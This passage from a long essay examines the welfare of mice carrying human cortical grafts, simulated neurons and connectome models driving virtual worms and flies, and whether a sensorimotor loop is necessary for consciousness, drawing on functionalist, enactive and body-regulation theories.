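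Two other results bear more directly on welfare. When the team applied heat or touch, all three groups pulled away to a similar degree. In a darkened chamber, the xenocortical mice spent less time in the centre than the other two groups and stood on their hind legs less often than the ordinary mice. Researchers conventionally treat both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety.

### A capacity to suffer that might change

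Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, served unpaid on an external ethics board for the project and has since written with Seth about the mice. According to Lavazza, Farahany and Seth point to the anxiety-like behaviour and propose checking the animals' welfare at preset intervals.

Ethical debate about animals with human brain cells has mostly focused on whether the animals might become more intelligent. Lavazza raises a different problem with the xenocortical mice. The experiment removes structures that may contribute to suffering and its expression, then fills the space with tissue that keeps developing, so a mouse's capacity to suffer might change during its life. It might come to suffer more, or have experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. It might also suffer as much as before but lose the usual ways of showing it. In each case, a technician looking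 for the familiar signs of distress could underestimate the harm.

The heat and touch results do little to answer this. Lavazza notes that pulling away from something doesn't show how it feels. The data support a stronger criticism, because the apallial mice, which lack most of their cortex, pulled away about as much as ordinary mice. The test evidently doesn't detect whatever the cortex contributes to pain, and it would be just as unlikely to detect a contribution from a graft that had replaced the cortex.

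The anxiety-like behaviour is more informative but still ambiguous. The graft seems to have brought the mice closer to normal on most measures, but in this behaviour they differed from both other groups, which is a reason to suspect an effect of the graft or the surgery. But a mouse with poor coordination might stand up less often because it has trouble balancing, and a mouse that explores less will spend less time in the centre whether or not it is anxious. Researchers could give some of the mice a drug that reduces anxiety. If the drug brought them back to the centre without making them more active overall, anxiety would be the better explanation.

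Paşca told Starr that "these are still mice", with a mouse's sense organs and deeper brain structures. This is a good reply to people who fear a human mind in a mouse's body, but it doesn't address Lavazza's concern about how much a mouse can suffer and whether anyone would notice. That concern would arise even if the transplanted tissue came from another mouse.

### Safeguards and the six-month limit

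The researchers sought bioethical advice before they began and convened an external committee that included a patient representative. They gave the mice extra food, kept them with their mothers longer than usual, used anaesthesia and pain relief for procedures, and tracked the animals' wellbeing. They recommend continued ethical scrutiny of future experiments. The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research require additional expert review of transplants like these and continuing monitoring of the animals.

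Lavazza accepts that these safeguards were substantial but thinks a full assessment should also count the harm involved in producing the animals. Being born without most of a cortex may be a burden even before any surgery. The breeders also killed most littermates with an intact cortex so that the altered pups would face less competition for resources. Kagan and colleagues argued that their cultures could spare animals, but that argument is harder to apply to these organoids, which became the basis for a new kind of animal experiment.

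The team ended its experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, this was before the cells could form a connection that researchers of human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany agrees with the decision but finds the cutoff puzzling. If an animal is on its way to becoming conscious, ending the experiment just before it does may not settle what people owe it.

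The line is also puzzling because, if it refers to the connection usually meant in debates about fetuses, between the thalamus and the cortex, the human tissue in the 2022 rats already had an early version of it. And a mouse that explores, remembers and seeks out other mice is very likely conscious regardless of what its graft is doing. The time limit makes better sense as a limit on changes that nobody can yet monitor. Lavazza similarly recommends stricter criteria for stopping as the graft matures, and Farahany and Seth want oversight committees to be able to pause a study if the usual signs of distress become unreliable.

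Such rules will matter more if researchers move to other species. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who was not involved in the study, told NPR that using the technique in larger, longer-lived animals would raise further questions. A graft that develops at a human pace would have many more years to mature in a pig or a monkey than in a mouse.

### Whose experience it would be

A rat is plausibly a subject of experience both before and after the transplant, so it would be a mistake to treat these animals as organoids that became sentient by acquiring a body. When a rat licks for water or avoids an open space, its behaviour is evidence about the rat. Similarly, a cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses that a deaf person can learn to use, but nobody infers from the person's enjoyment of music that the implant enjoys it too.

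Unlike an implant, though, a graft consists of neurons, and it might come to help produce the host's experience. In that case the animal's experiences could change without a second subject appearing. Lavazza's argument concerns this possibility, which gives researchers a reason to watch the whole animal closely but not to count the graft as another patient.

A separate subject is harder to rule out when a graft is large and only loosely connected to its host. The xenocortical grafts showed coordinated activity across millions of human neurons, and Cottier reports that it is unclear how much these interacted with mouse neurons. Muotri similarly complains that the method makes it hard to tell the activity of the two kinds of neuron apart. But the grafts were immature, and the case for a second subject in such a graft is no better than the case for consciousness in a cortical organoid of similar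 maturity. If the graft later became well connected to its host, it would have more of the features that theories of consciousness require, but it would also be harder to regard as separate from the mouse.

A modeller could try a similar transplant in software by adding a simulated patch of human cortex to an emulated mouse. Simulated neurons need no blood and grow only if someone programs them to, so the emulated mouse wouldn't have to do much of what a living host does for transplanted tissue. The patch and the mouse would still exchange signals, and it would still be hard to attribute any sentience to the patch, because the emulated mouse might already be sentient. To learn what a body adds to a simulated fragment, the modeller would have to connect it to a body that no other brain controls.

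## Simulated neurons connected to simulated bodies

Researchers have already connected simulated neurons to simulated bodies that no other brain controls. Some of these networks have a hundred neurons and steer a disc around a box, while the largest reproduce the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Most use a simplified model of a neuron and, if the network has to learn, a rule for changing its synapses.

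### A neuron in two equations

The simulated patch of cortex in the introductory example consists of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. So does the fly nervous system simulated by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Each neuron in the fly simulation follows two equations:

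τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,  τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The constant τₘ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τₛ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to v₀, and it does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike raises g in each target neuron by 0.275 millivolts per connecting synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

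When a resting neuron receives a spike through 100 excitatory synapses, its g jumps to 27.5 millivolts and then fades. The voltage follows slowly and peaks about nine milliseconds later at −47.7 millivolts, so the neuron doesn't fire. If two such spikes arrive together, g jumps to 55 millivolts and the voltage crosses the threshold after about four milliseconds. If an inhibitory spike through 100 synapses arrives with them, it cancels one of the two and the neuron doesn't fire. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, this arithmetic is all that happens inside the 172,433 neurons, which are connected by 35.7 million synapses.

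### A simulated culture that learned to steer

In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Zenas Chao, Douglas Bakkum and Steve Potter developed their training method on a simulated culture with 1,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, 50,000 synapses and 60 virtual electrodes. The culture controlled an animat, a simulated animal, in a circular arena with a radius of 50 units. The experimenters wanted the animat to stay within 5 units of the centre.

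Every five seconds, the software stimulated three electrodes in an order that depended on which quarter of the arena the animat was in. The location of the spikes in the next tenth of a second determined the direction of the animat's next step. The team first adjusted the conversion from spikes to steps so that the animat moved towards the centre from every quarter. Ten minutes later, the team swapped the signals for two opposite quarters. The animat now moved outwards in both quarters, and only a change in the network's responses could bring it back.

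Whenever the animat moved outwards, the software repeatedly stimulated a pair of electrodes, choosing from 660 patterns for each quarter. It became more likely to choose a pattern again if the next step improved, and less likely if the next step got worse. The animat recovered in 10 of 15 simulations, after 89 minutes on average. In those ten, its success rate fell from 63% to 10% after the swap and then rose to 54%.

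The team then reran the ten successful simulations from the same starting state, changing one thing each time. When it switched off synaptic plasticity, the success rate stayed at about 6%. When it replayed the training pulses from the successful run, so that they no longer depended on what the animat had just done, the rate reached only 12%. The network therefore needed both modifiable synapses and feedback that depended on the animat's behavior.

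This result shows the source of the improvement more clearly than most experiments on living tissue can. The software chose the training pulses but never chose a step, and the conversion from spikes to steps stayed fixed, so the improvement had to be in the network. The experimenters' choices still mattered. When they selected sensory signals whose responses were neither too localised nor too similar, all ten new simulations succeeded. As with the organoids that balanced a pole, only the software contained an explicit goal.

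### Learning to end stimulation, or to stop responding to it

Lana Sinapayen, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami removed the training algorithm altogether. Their networks, like Shahaf and Marom's living cultures, learn whatever behaviour ends stimulation, and all the learning comes from spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Autopoiesis*, write the rule as follows:

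Δw = A₊ (1 − 1/τ₊)^Δt  if the receiving neuron fires Δt milliseconds after the sender
Δw = −A₋ (1 − 1/τ₋)^Δt  if it fires Δt milliseconds before the sender

Here w is the strength of the synapse. The constants A₊ and A₋ set the largest gain and loss, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect shrinks as the spikes get further apart. In one version, A₊ is 1, τ₊ is 20, A₋ is 1.1 and τ₋ is 24, so losses are slightly larger than gains.

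Suppose pulses make an input neuron fire every 10 milliseconds, and an output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after one of them. The synapse between them gains 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If the stimulation continues, the input neuron fires again 5 milliseconds after the output neuron, and the synapse loses 1.1 × 0.958⁵, or 0.89, for a net change of −0.12. But if the output neuron's spike switches the stimulation off for a second or more, the next input spike comes too late to noticeably affect the synapse, which keeps its gain. After ten such output spikes, the synapse has gained 7.7 if the spikes switch the stimulation off, compared with a loss of 1.2 if they don't.

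*Learning by stimulation avoidance* used a similar rule in a network of 100 neurons, slightly more elaborate than integrate-and-fire neurons, that steered a simulated robot. The robot's distance sensors stimulated the network when the robot came near a wall, and the network had no separate reward signal. By the end, the robot spent 43% of its time near walls, compared with 64% for robots whose networks received constant stimulation regardless of position. The figure was over 80% when the constant stimulation was only as strong, on average, as what the learning robots received.

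Masumori and colleagues then looked for the same effect in living rat cultures of roughly 50 to 100 cells. In a simple virtual corridor, the cultures took less and less time to turn a robot away from the wall. With a real two-wheeled robot, which was harder to control, only two of five experiments succeeded. When a culture couldn't control the stimulation, most of its neurons gradually responded less to it, but the directly stimulated neurons kept firing. The simulated networks did the same if losses slightly outweighed gains, as in the worked example.

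This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the cultures and the simulations worked in the same way. The cultures stopped responding to pulses delivered once a second, a rate at which the losses in the worked example would be practically zero. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that their two-neuron analysis requires much faster stimulation. Some of their statistics are also puzzling. They report a p-value of 0.023 from a signed-rank test on three failed experiments, but with three pairs this test can't give a value below 0.125.

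The simulations give further reason to doubt that avoidance in cultured neurons is a sign of distress, because a hundred simple simulated neurons with a plasticity rule behave in much the same way.

### Worms that crawl

A more ambitious approach is to copy the wiring of a real animal. The nematode worm *C. elegans* is an obvious place to begin because it has only about 300 neurons. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), integrated models in the style of OpenWorm, a long-running public project, remained largely open loop. BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma and colleagues at Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center published in December 2024, closes the loop by feeding input from a simulated environment to sensory neurons, while motor neurons drive muscles that bend a three-dimensional body, and the resulting movement changes the input. The simulated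 worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do.

BAAIWorm's neurons are much more detailed than integrate-and-fire neurons, and their branches have separate voltages. The modellers took the neurons' shapes and connections from anatomical data and tuned the connection strengths to match recorded activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes the result as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a complete copy of the worm's nervous system.

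Another model was built with modWorm, the software described in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*. It uses the complete connectome and feeds the body's posture back to the neurons, which closes the loop between nerves and muscles. In tests, the experimenter makes it crawl forwards or backwards by stimulating the appropriate neurons or pushing the body.

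### Flies with trained controllers

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. It describes the brain as a published integrate-and-fire model with about 140,000 neurons, whose connections come from a real fly. The body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers based on X-ray scans of a fly. To connect the two, the company reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. One sets forward speed, two control turning and others trigger grooming or feeding. Controllers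 trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The company set the conversion from firing to movement by hand.

Eon's loop is closed, since walking changes what the fly tastes and taste changes the brain's activity every 15 milliseconds. But the loop is narrow. Activity from the fly's eyes hardly affects its behaviour, so the company calls that activity "decorative". The leg movements come from the trained controllers, and the wiring mostly determines when they are used.

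Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and others connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a decoder between them. The body walked like a fly, even though a worm's nervous system contains no instructions for six legs. This showed that when the interface has been trained, a realistic walk is not evidence that the wiring produces it.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead uses the fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network, which reinforcement learning then trains to move a body. The measured wiring determines which units can influence each other, but the training happens inside the network, so the resulting skill depends on that training.

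### Flies without training

Minnick and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested what the wiring can do by itself. They used a map of one adult female fly's brain and nerve cord. *Nature* published the map in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The nerve cord is the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so this network includes the motor neurons that Eon's brain-only model lacks. The team did no training and kept the earlier brain model's settings.

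Without a body, the network reproduced some known pathways. Stimulating the neurons that detect sugar activated the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and adding a bitter taste suppressed the response. When the team rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, stimulating the sugar-detecting neurons no longer activated the motor neuron. Seven of 15 such pathways worked as they do in the animal and depended on the wiring.

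Inside NeuroMechFly, the network reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for the rewired network. Minnick and colleagues conclude that navigation comes from the measured wiring. But a hand-written rule computed the turns:

turn towards the odour ∝ V × (difference in odour between left and right)

The network contributes V, the balance between neurons that drive approach and neurons that drive avoidance. When Minnick and colleagues fixed V at about its normal value, the rewired fly reached 2.55 of 3 sources in a simpler arena, compared with 0.10 when V wasn't fixed. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

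Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and tested this further. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of 32 sources, fewer than the original's 30.25, so the copy wasn't exact. With the odour rule switched off, it reached 1.9, the same as a random walk. With V fixed at 1, it reached 23.5 with the intact network and 22.9 with a shuffled one. The fly needed the rule and a suitable value of V, but the choice of network made almost no difference. Together with the original team's result, this is good evidence that the wiring wasn't responsible for the navigation.

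Muñoz Arias also built a fly whose loop runs through individual joints. Spikes in the motor neurons turn the joints, and the joints' angles and loads determine the firing of the sensory neurons. The experiments used one female and one male connectome. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons' firing opposed the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, and shuffling the wiring usually weakened or abolished it. But neither network could hold the body up or coordinate six legs, and a flying version tipped over within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers that the connectome could steer to make the fly walk and fly stably.

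So far, the simulated flies that behave most like real ones get most of their skill from something other than their neural wiring. The wiring supplies reflexes and commands, which is a real scientific result but far from an uploaded animal.

### A fly that learned to avoid an odour

One of Minnick and colleagues' experiments looks particularly relevant to welfare. They paired an odour with a reinforcement signal that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. All 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it. Training lowered V from 1.41 to −0.33.

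The team calls V the "valence", as is usual in research on flies. Like the DishBrain team's "sentience", this is a technical term that doesn't imply a feeling. V is a number calculated from spike counts, and the fly turned away because V became negative and the steering rule multiplied by it.

In a laboratory, the reinforcement would typically be an electric shock. In the simulation, the software instead weakened the synapses directly, without activating neurons that detect harm or the network's own dopamine neurons, which would normally carry the signal. The flies' synapses therefore changed as they would after a punishment, but the punishment itself was not simulated, so the flies' avoidance is poor evidence that anything unpleasant happened to them.

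The learning was also less lifelike than it appears. In the unmodified network, the reinforcement signal had almost the same effect without the odour, because two thirds of the relevant neurons in the mushroom body were firing all the time. The team had to cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength before the flies learned to avoid an odour because it had been paired with the signal.

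### What the models copy and what they leave out

All these models copy something about how neurons signal to one another. The fly models include which neurons connect, how many synapses they share and whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, which is inferred from its predicted chemistry. They either leave out plasticity or limit it to a few synapses. The simulated cultures include plasticity, but their wiring is random.

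Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out things that affect behaviour. It shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are. The map of the fly also omits electrical connections, through which current passes directly from one neuron to the next. In a living fly, one such connection helps the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape, activate the neuron for jumping. Minnick and colleagues had to add this connection by hand before their network could pass on the signal.

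The models contain hardly any of the chemistry that changes an animal's state. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, but the simulated fly didn't, and nothing in it could count as thirst. Eon Systems says its fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and arousal. The models' neurons also never divide, wither or send out new branches.

The simulated neurons also don't have to keep themselves alive. A living neuron constantly uses energy to maintain its voltage, replace its proteins and repair its membrane, and it dies if it stops. Muñoz Arias accounts exactly for the energy that flows through the fly's artificial muscles and compares their supply to a metabolism, but the simulated neurons' ability to fire doesn't depend on that energy.

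Masumori and colleagues say their networks show "neural autopoiesis". Autopoiesis is the process by which a living thing keeps producing its own parts and boundary, as a cell does with its membrane. They propose that a network draws its own boundary by strengthening connections from inputs it can control and weakening connections from those it can't. But the network doesn't produce its neurons, which would go on existing even if it learned nothing.

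### Whether the right organisation is enough

Whether these omissions matter for consciousness depends partly on what consciousness is. Functionalists think something is a mental state because of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, a program with the same organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious too. Metabolism would matter only if it changed how the parts of the brain affected each other.

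The philosopher David Chalmers argues for this conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would. The person's behaviour never changes. If their experience faded during the process, they would at some point see only faint colours while sincerely insisting that the colours were vivid, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the experience would stay the same.

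The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote the paper on islands of awareness, doubts that such chips are possible. Neurons also manage their own energy and waste, which may influence when they fire, so a perfect replacement might need a metabolism. A functionalist can reply that the chip would only have to calculate what the metabolism would do. That seems right in principle, but it means that a model neuron with only a voltage and a threshold may be far too simple.

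Seth also argues for a connection between consciousness and life. In his view, a brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the condition of its body, and feelings are how the animal experiences that regulation. The regulation extends down to individual cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves. A simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The philosopher John Searle used the rainstorm comparison to argue that running a program is not enough for a mind.

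Functionalists answer that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess. The comparison with rain therefore only convinces someone who already thinks that consciousness is more like rain than like addition. Seth's view is more convincing about feelings than about experience in general. Low blood sugar is clearly bad for an animal, but it is hard to see what could be bad for a network that runs equally well whatever happens to its body. Although this explains what feelings are for in animals, it doesn't prove that only living things can have them.

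Other views put the difference in the physical machine. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, thinks that large-scale electrical patterns in the brain may matter as well as the signals between particular neurons. A computer can calculate those patterns without producing them. Integrated information theory is the theory most favourable to consciousness in isolated organoids, but it is among the least favourable to consciousness in simulations, because it holds that consciousness depends on physical causes and effects inside the hardware and not on the program. Its supporters say that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while perfectly simulating a human brain, although hardware whose circuits were physically connected like neurons might have much more.

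None of these positions gives much reason to worry about the current simulated flies. The biological views exclude them because nothing in them is alive, and functionalism excludes them because they lack the right organisation. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a network that fires two thirds of its odour-memory neurons in response to any smell, where a real fly fires 5 to 10%, isn't yet a simulation of a fly's brain, let alone an emulation. The disagreement will matter more as the models become more like real flies, because a functionalist should become more concerned while someone with Seth's view need not.

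### Where simulations go further than dishes

Neurons in a dish have everything on the list of omissions. They use energy, repair themselves, grow and respond to chemicals. But simulations have features that no dish has, so a simulated fragment is not simply a lesser version of the tissue with fewer reasons for concern.

The most important feature is mature wiring, which flat cultures lack. Like the model that copies the wiring of mouse visual cortex, the fly networks take their connections from animals that had lived in a body, though they have fewer neurons than DishBrain. Since insects may feel pain, a functionalist could reasonably worry more about an accurate emulation of a fly than about a culture that plays Pong.

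Simulations can also run for longer. Chao, Bakkum and Potter ran each network for seven simulated hours to let its synapses settle before the experiment began. DishBrain's cells could not have survived a session nearly that long. Researchers also routinely copy simulated nervous systems. Minnick and colleagues' main navigation experiment consisted of 540 runs, all based on one fly's nervous system.

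Exact control over a simulation is useful for science but complicates the ethics. A programmer can turn off plasticity, hold a single number fixed or return the network to its state before training, and these teams used such controls to find out what their networks contributed. The same control would let someone keep a network in one state indefinitely, whereas in tissue exhaustion or death would eventually end that state.

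Replacing cultures with simulations would therefore reduce the risk of suffering only on some views of consciousness. It would remove the risk if consciousness requires life, but if organisation is enough for consciousness, an accurate simulation could carry more risk than the culture it replaced, and a researcher could run a thousand such simulations overnight.

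## Whether a sensorimotor loop is necessary or sufficient for consciousness

The main cases differ in much more than whether they have a loop.

| Case | Maturity | Coupling to a world | Learning | Regulation of a body | Evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid in a dish | Some cells reach postnatal stages, but without a brain's architecture | None | Not tested in isolation | None | Very weak: bursts like a premature infant's |
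| Disconnected human hemisphere | Cortex that developed in a child's body | None, or a trace of smell | Unknown | None, though the body keeps it alive | Mixed: familiar networks, but sleep-like slow waves |
| Cortical slices trained with light | Cortex in a dish | Open loop | A time interval | None | None beyond learning |
| DishBrain | Immature flat culture | Closed loop with contingent feedback | Modest, within a session | None | None beyond learning |
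| Pole-balancing organoids | Immature mouse organoids | Closed loop with training pulses | Lost within 45 minutes | None | None beyond learning |
| Simulated fly | Adult wiring, very simple neurons | Closed loop with a virtual body | At a few synapses | None | None |
| Human grafts in rats and mice | Fetal-stage tissue in a living brain | Through the animal's senses and muscles | By the animal | By the animal | Strong for the animal, very weak for the graft |

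Comparing these cases can't show what a loop contributes, because no two of them differ only in the loop. The disconnected hemisphere has no loop, but it is also the most mature human tissue in the table, and the dishes with loops contain immature tissue. Among these cases, the only strong evidence of experience comes from whole animals. Better evidence about the loop comes from people who are dreaming or paralysed, and from simple machines that have loops.

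### Four roles for a loop

Suppose an organoid plays a game for a year, and someone then switches the game off for an hour while the organoid stays alive and active. The effect on its experience, if it has any, depends on the role the sensorimotor loop played.

If an organoid has experiences while playing Pong, the effect of disconnecting it from the game depends on the role of the sensorimotor loop. If the role is constitutive, the loop is part of what the experience consists of, and the experience stops with the game. If the role is developmental, the loop shaped the organoid's connections as they formed, and the experience can continue without it. If the role is purely evidential, disconnection doesn't affect the experience, but observers no longer have behaviour from which to infer it.

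The loop may also have been a source of good or bad feelings. Perhaps the organoid had experiences all along, but only missing the ball felt bad. Switching off the game would then be a relief. Alternatively, playing well may have been the organoid's only way to end a bad state, and switching off the game would leave it with no way to end it.

A loop could play several of these roles at once. Even if it is not necessary for consciousness, it could matter a great deal for welfare by determining whether experiences are pleasant or unpleasant.

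### Experience as something a creature does

The best-known argument for a constitutive role comes from O'Regan and Noë's *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They propose that seeing is a way of exploring the environment. On their account, a creature that sees has a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which its movements change its sensory input. Many other theories hold that the brain builds an internal representation of the scene and that activating it produces the experience of seeing. O'Regan and Noë object that this doesn't explain how a representation could produce an experience.

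O’Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, give the example of a sponge. Its felt softness consists in the fact that it squishes when someone presses it. Colour is harder, because a red surface reflects different light in a white room and a blue room and yet looks red in both. The theory's answer is that a simple rule connects the light falling on the surface with the light coming off it:

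r = A l

Here l lists the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor to the incoming light, r lists their responses to the reflected light, and A is a three-by-three table of numbers that differs from colour to colour. In a simplified example, a red surface multiplies the first response by 0.8, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.1. White light of (1, 1, 1) comes back as (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and bluish light of (0.4, 0.6, 1) comes back as (0.32, 0.12, 0.1), with the same A in both cases. On this theory, to see red is to engage with a surface whose reflected light changes with the incoming light in the way given by the A for red.

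This seems to imply that an isolated organoid sees and feels nothing, because it cannot move and so has no contingencies to master. But O'Regan and Degenaar say that someone can perceive without moving at the time. A dancer who pauses for an instant is still dancing, and a person who stares at a tomato without moving is still ready for the changes that moving would bring. O'Regan and Degenaar use the same idea to explain dreams and hallucinations.

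That makes the theory more plausible but weakens the case that the loop has a constitutive role. If a dreamer has experiences because of a readiness for changes that don't occur, then experience depends on that readiness rather than on a working loop. Readiness is a fact about the nervous system and what it would do, and it can persist after the loop that produced it is gone.

### A vat that turns into a body

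Philosophers often imagine a supercomputer stimulating a brain in a vat so that the brain has an ordinary person's experiences. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what the vat would have to do.

To keep the brain alive, the vat would need a pump, a system for replacing oxygen, glucose and other molecules, and a circulation that responds to local demand, because active neurons need more blood within moments. The brain's needs at any instant depend largely on activity it generates itself, so the brain would have to regulate the vat as much as the vat regulated the brain. The vat would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve to match the brain's commands to move its eyes. It could not store a response to every possible command because there are too many combinations, so the practical solution is to give the brain artificial sense organs and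 let it control them.

Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that a vat good enough to keep a brain conscious would be a substitute body. They support the enactive view that consciousness is a process by which a whole organism regulates its life while interacting with its surroundings. They mainly ask what makes a creature conscious at all, rather than what makes it see red instead of green. Most experiments on the brain activity behind particular experiences use people who are already awake, so they reveal little about the background condition of being conscious. This matters for organoids because the dispute is over whether they have any experience, not which experiences they have.

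The philosopher Ned Block objects that this approach confuses what causes experience with what constitutes it. In his view, a body may be needed to bring about the right brain activity, but if that activity somehow arose without a body, the experience would occur too. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that science gives no reason to believe this about a free-floating brain. They also say that a disembodied brain going through the same states as an embodied one wouldn't be experiencing anything, just as a disembodied stomach going through the motions of digestion wouldn't be digesting.

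The stomach comparison is circular. A stomach can't digest without food because digestion is something that happens to food, but the dispute is over whether experience also requires something outside the brain. The vat argument is better, but it shows only that a brain needs elaborate support. A diver needs an air supply that responds to every breath, and nobody concludes that the air tank is part of the diver's mind.

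Another objection, from the philosopher Andy Clark, is that experience may depend on neurons firing together with millisecond precision, and the body may be too slow to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light gets through the eye faster than the brain builds up coordinated activity, and that fast events in the brain could be necessary for experience without being sufficient. Clark's objection would be weaker against DishBrain, because its loop took about five milliseconds.

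The enactive view links consciousness to two features: being a living system that sustains itself, and having control over contact with the world. These usually occur together, but the disconnected hemisphere has a living body around it without that control, and a simulated fly has the control without a living body. Someone who holds the enactive view needs to say whether either feature alone would give some experience.

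### Feelings and the state of the body

Contact with the outside world matters much less in some accounts. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that the nervous system continually maps the state of the body to regulate it, and that a basic feeling of being a self arises from this process. Solms and Seth also trace feeling to the regulation of the body. In these accounts, the essential loop runs from the brain to the heart, gut and glands and back.

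If consciousness depends on the loop through which a brain helps keep its body alive, connecting neurons to Pong adds the wrong kind of loop, since the culture's survival doesn't depend on how well it plays. A person who can't move or feel their limbs still has most of the required loop.

These accounts are most persuasive about feelings such as hunger, which plausibly feels bad because the body needs food. It is less clear that seeing a colour requires regulating a body. Damasio suspects that a disembodied brain given realistic artificial body signals "might indeed have some mind", though not a normal one.

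It also matters whether the regulation has to be real. Suppose the simulated patch of cortex in the introductory example has an energy counter that stops the program at zero. The programmer then removes the stop, but the counter never reaches zero anyway. Every calculation is the same as before, yet the patch no longer depends on its own behaviour to keep running. If only the calculations matter, its experience, if any, is unchanged. If feelings require a real risk of ceasing to exist, deleting one unused line of code took away any feelings it had. The second view is hard to believe about a program but easier to believe about an animal, in which every cell is at risk and nobody could remove that risk with such a small change.

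### Dreams, paralysis and loops inside the brain

The strongest evidence against a constitutive role for the sensorimotor loop comes from human dreaming and from awareness during surgery. During REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the brainstem blocks signals to most muscles, and little sensory input gets through. A dreamer may experience running down a street while their legs stay still. Some surgical patients become conscious while paralysed by a drug, and can hear and feel the operation but cannot signal for it to stop.

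A paralysed patient has lost most output but still has input, like a fragment in an open loop, so awareness under paralysis shows that experience doesn't require control over what happens next. Dreaming reduces both input and output. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme possibility, in which brain damage leaves a patient conscious but unable either to respond or to sense a doctor's commands. Paralysis and dreaming count against the strictest form of the sensorimotor theory, but hardly at all against Damasio's theory, because the loop between brain and body remains. The heart keeps beating and the brainstem keeps monitoring it.

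Several leading theories also place the important loops inside the brain. In neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent-processing theory, signals first sweep quickly from the eye up through the visual areas, and then higher areas send feedback to lower ones. The first sweep can guide a quick reaction without any experience, and seeing becomes conscious when the feedback begins. In global workspace theory, information is conscious once it is available to many processes in the brain. One of these processes may control movement, but the information is conscious whether or not the person moves.

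Under either theory, playing a game does not count as evidence that a fragment is conscious. Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, check DishBrain against both. They compare its response to the ball with Lamme's fast sweep and find little of the feedback his theory requires, because a flat culture has no layers or higher areas. They also find that DishBrain lacks several processes the workspace is supposed to serve, such as long-term memory and a system for assigning value.

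Montoya and Montoya think integrated information theory does allow the culture to be conscious. They infer that it has a high value of Φ, the theory's measure of integration, because of how it fired and because it played better when it received denser sensory information. This inference is weak because Φ depends on how the parts of a system constrain one another's possible states, which neither a firing rate nor a game score measures. The loop also has no special importance in the theory, so if the neurons were integrated enough to be conscious during the game, they may have been just as integrated the day before.

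People's experiences, such as dreaming, should count for more here than theories of consciousness, because we are much more certain that people dream than that any one theory is right. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and an analysis in which only 15% of experiments challenged a theory. With so many theories and so few results that challenge them, someone could find a theory to support almost any view of organoids.

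### The reply that dreamers have had bodies

Defenders of embodiment, such as Croxford and Bayne, can answer that every dreamer and paralysed patient has a history of living in a body. They would then be conceding that a sensorimotor loop is not constitutive of consciousness from moment to moment, and relying instead on its role in development.

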